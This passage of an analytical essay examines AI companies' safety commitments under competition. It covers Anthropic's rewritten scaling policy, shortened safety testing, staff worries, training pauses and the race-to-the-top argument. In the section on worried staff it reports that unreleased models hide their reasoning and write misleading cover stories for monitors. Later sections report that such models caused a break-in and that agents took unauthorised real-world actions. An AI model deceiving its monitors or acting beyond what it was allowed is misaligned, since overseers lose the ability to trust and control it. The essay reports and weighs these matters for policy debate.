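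When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it described other difficulties. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards that more dangerous models would need might be impossible for one company to build, and the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose. An executive put more weight on rivals, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

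Some critics felt misled because they had understood the old promise to be unconditional. The 2025 footnote shows that it wasn't entirely so, though few readers would have guessed how much depended on that footnote. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he preferred that it do so openly rather than quietly break the rules later. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also found the new policy more honest, but worried that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

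### What is left of the promise

Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix on competitors. These models are AIs that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level is safe, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If a competitor merely has one better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

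None of this covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the case the best-effort position is about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it doesn't promise to. The promise that applies when one company is far ahead may not apply often either, because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

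The July revision narrowed the promises a little further. Anthropic clarified that AI progress must speed up to meet the test of dramatic acceleration. Steady progress does not meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

In a close race, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other developers already impose. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the outside trust must approve it, and the company must publish its comparison with competitors. OpenAI's clause uses similar reasoning, because it depends on whether looser safeguards would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

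The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, he gains little from a second one. It is much weaker for accidents, because a rival's recklessness barely reduces the risk that a company adds by relaxing its own safeguards. Suppose three companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of an AI and causing a catastrophe. If one of them relaxes its safeguards and its own risk rises to 4 per cent, the total risk rises by 2.94 percentage points. If a rival's risk were already 5 per cent, the same decision would add 2.82 points.

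### Less time for testing

OpenAI has also cut the time it spends on safety tests. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of the later model o3 had less than a week. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A year earlier, the *Washington Post* had reported that OpenAI squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date.

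OpenAI said it had not cut corners on GPT-4o, though the launch had been stressful for its staff. It attributed the shorter tests in 2025 partly to automation. Its revised framework, which The Decoder notes came shortly after the reports, combines automated tests with in-depth reviews.

Automation is a fair answer for dangers that somebody has already written a test for, but it is less convincing for those that people discover by trying things out. If testers take 60 days on average to notice a problem, and are equally likely to notice it each day until they do, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding it in 180 days but only an 11 per cent chance in a week. To do as well in a week, they would have to search about 26 times as fast.

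Anthropic's time pressure came instead from its own first policy, which required a full set of tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that it finished one set three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. Those tests might have missed dangerous abilities. Anthropic judged that this had posed little risk, but it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A longer interval isn't necessarily a weaker rule, since it can allow more careful testing.

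Some studies take too long even when companies allow more time for testing. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biology, but found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A company that spent six months testing each release would still fall behind if it trained a better model every few months. Competition leaves researchers knowing less about the newest models, partly because companies shorten the tests and partly because they replace the models so quickly.

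### Staff who left and staff who are worried

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company broke up the team and moved its members to other groups.

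A resignation shows that someone lost an argument about priorities, but not necessarily that they were right. People who are content with their company's safety work have no reason to publish a letter about it. In November 2026, however, similar worries came from inside the companies. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies told Axios that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released.

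According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models hide their reasoning, or write a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understand the possible consequences of releasing these models said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

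An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

The sources were anonymous, and readers can't tell from the article how many of their colleagues agree with them. But their technical claims fit what both companies have published about models becoming harder to monitor. The evidence about motives is weaker, because the employees were describing what they feared executives would do, and the companies were still holding the models back at the time.

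Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it wouldn't end the race, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. It wouldn't prevent accidents either. Mills writes that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The company's policy allows it 30 days to publish an analysis after it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and the model may be in use during that time.

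### Why companies do little theory

Companies publish far more safety research on methods for existing kinds of AI than on theory. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams counted safety papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or none on safety by design, which means building AI in new ways that allow stronger guarantees. Of their categories, this is the closest to the goal of Friendly AI theory. The count leaves out research that companies keep secret.

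Anthropic's public safety goals for 2026 follow the same pattern. They include automatically finding weaknesses in its safeguards, keeping records of all important AI development, checking that Claude follows its constitution and trying unusual approaches to security. None requires a theory of how training produces goals. This is partly because the company wants goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable" and that it can grade itself on in public. Defining friendliness doesn't qualify because researchers can't honestly promise to do it by the end of the year.

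Theory could have lost out for two reasons. It may be a poor approach, or it may be a good one that would take too long. Suppose a practical method takes a year to develop and reduces the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. A theory takes 15 years, has a 30 per cent chance of success and would reduce the risk by 40 points. Neither is any use if the deadline comes first:

| Yearly chance that the deadline arrives | Expected benefit of the method | Expected benefit of the theory |
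|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 points | 8.9 points |
| 20% | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

The theory is just as good in the second row as in the first. A company that expects AGI soon would still be right to prefer the method, at least if nobody else was likely to use the extra time better.

Google DeepMind's researchers openly reason this way when they choose projects. But urgency can't be the whole explanation. MIRI had no product to release, so commercial competition influenced it least, yet its attempt to build AI on new foundations still largely failed.

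Companies would have a reason to prefer practical methods even if AGI were a century away. A method that stops a model from cheating makes it a better product, while a theorem about an idealised agent doesn't. So how companies divide their research between theory and practical methods mostly reflects what is useful to an organisation that has to release another model soon. It is poor evidence about which kind of work would do the most to prevent a catastrophe. If theory deserves more effort, the money will probably have to come from governments, universities and charities.

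### When companies have held back

AI companies have paused training despite competition. OpenAI halted training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Kahn (2026), and paused again in September. Anthropic also paused training after its own agents took unauthorised actions in the real world. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited an open letter on slowing down for the pauses. Both companies had endorsed the letter within hours of its publication. They also asked METR, an independent AI evaluator, to review the incidents. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, called the episode a possible success story but asked companies to act "proactively" next time.

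Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. As part of the same effort, the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

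Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. He expected more from another of the company's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model to improve later ones. He estimated that keeping this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

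These figures come from the group's own model and are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. They measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive, so a company that spends six weeks on security and has 100 more people working on safety may benefit more than a delay of two or three days would imply. But the whole delay is tiny compared with the time the theory would need.

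Caution may also hurt a company less than it fears. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. If investors and customers reward caution, a company gains less from dropping precautions than it would in the simplest race models. But one rise in a share price is weak evidence, particularly when the delay is short. Investors might react very differently to a pause of several years.

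Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can improve safety through what he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first.

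The frameworks are good evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices, but companies may copy weaker rules as readily as stronger ones. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure to neglect safety is "very real". In September, Amodei (2026) concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending more on safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow down. He thinks a company influences its rivals more when it is in the lead, but admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

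The best argument for staying in the race is that safety researchers need the newest models. Anthropic set out to build a system that would find as many ways around its biological-weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with the results of several months of reward schemes. An outside group could hardly have done this without access to the company's safeguards and records.

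But researchers can study the models of a company in the race without working for it. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every leading developer. If the law did, a careful group could do much of this research without building AGI. That would greatly weaken Anthropic's claim that a developer that paused could no longer do safety research, as long as the paused developer's rivals let its researchers in.
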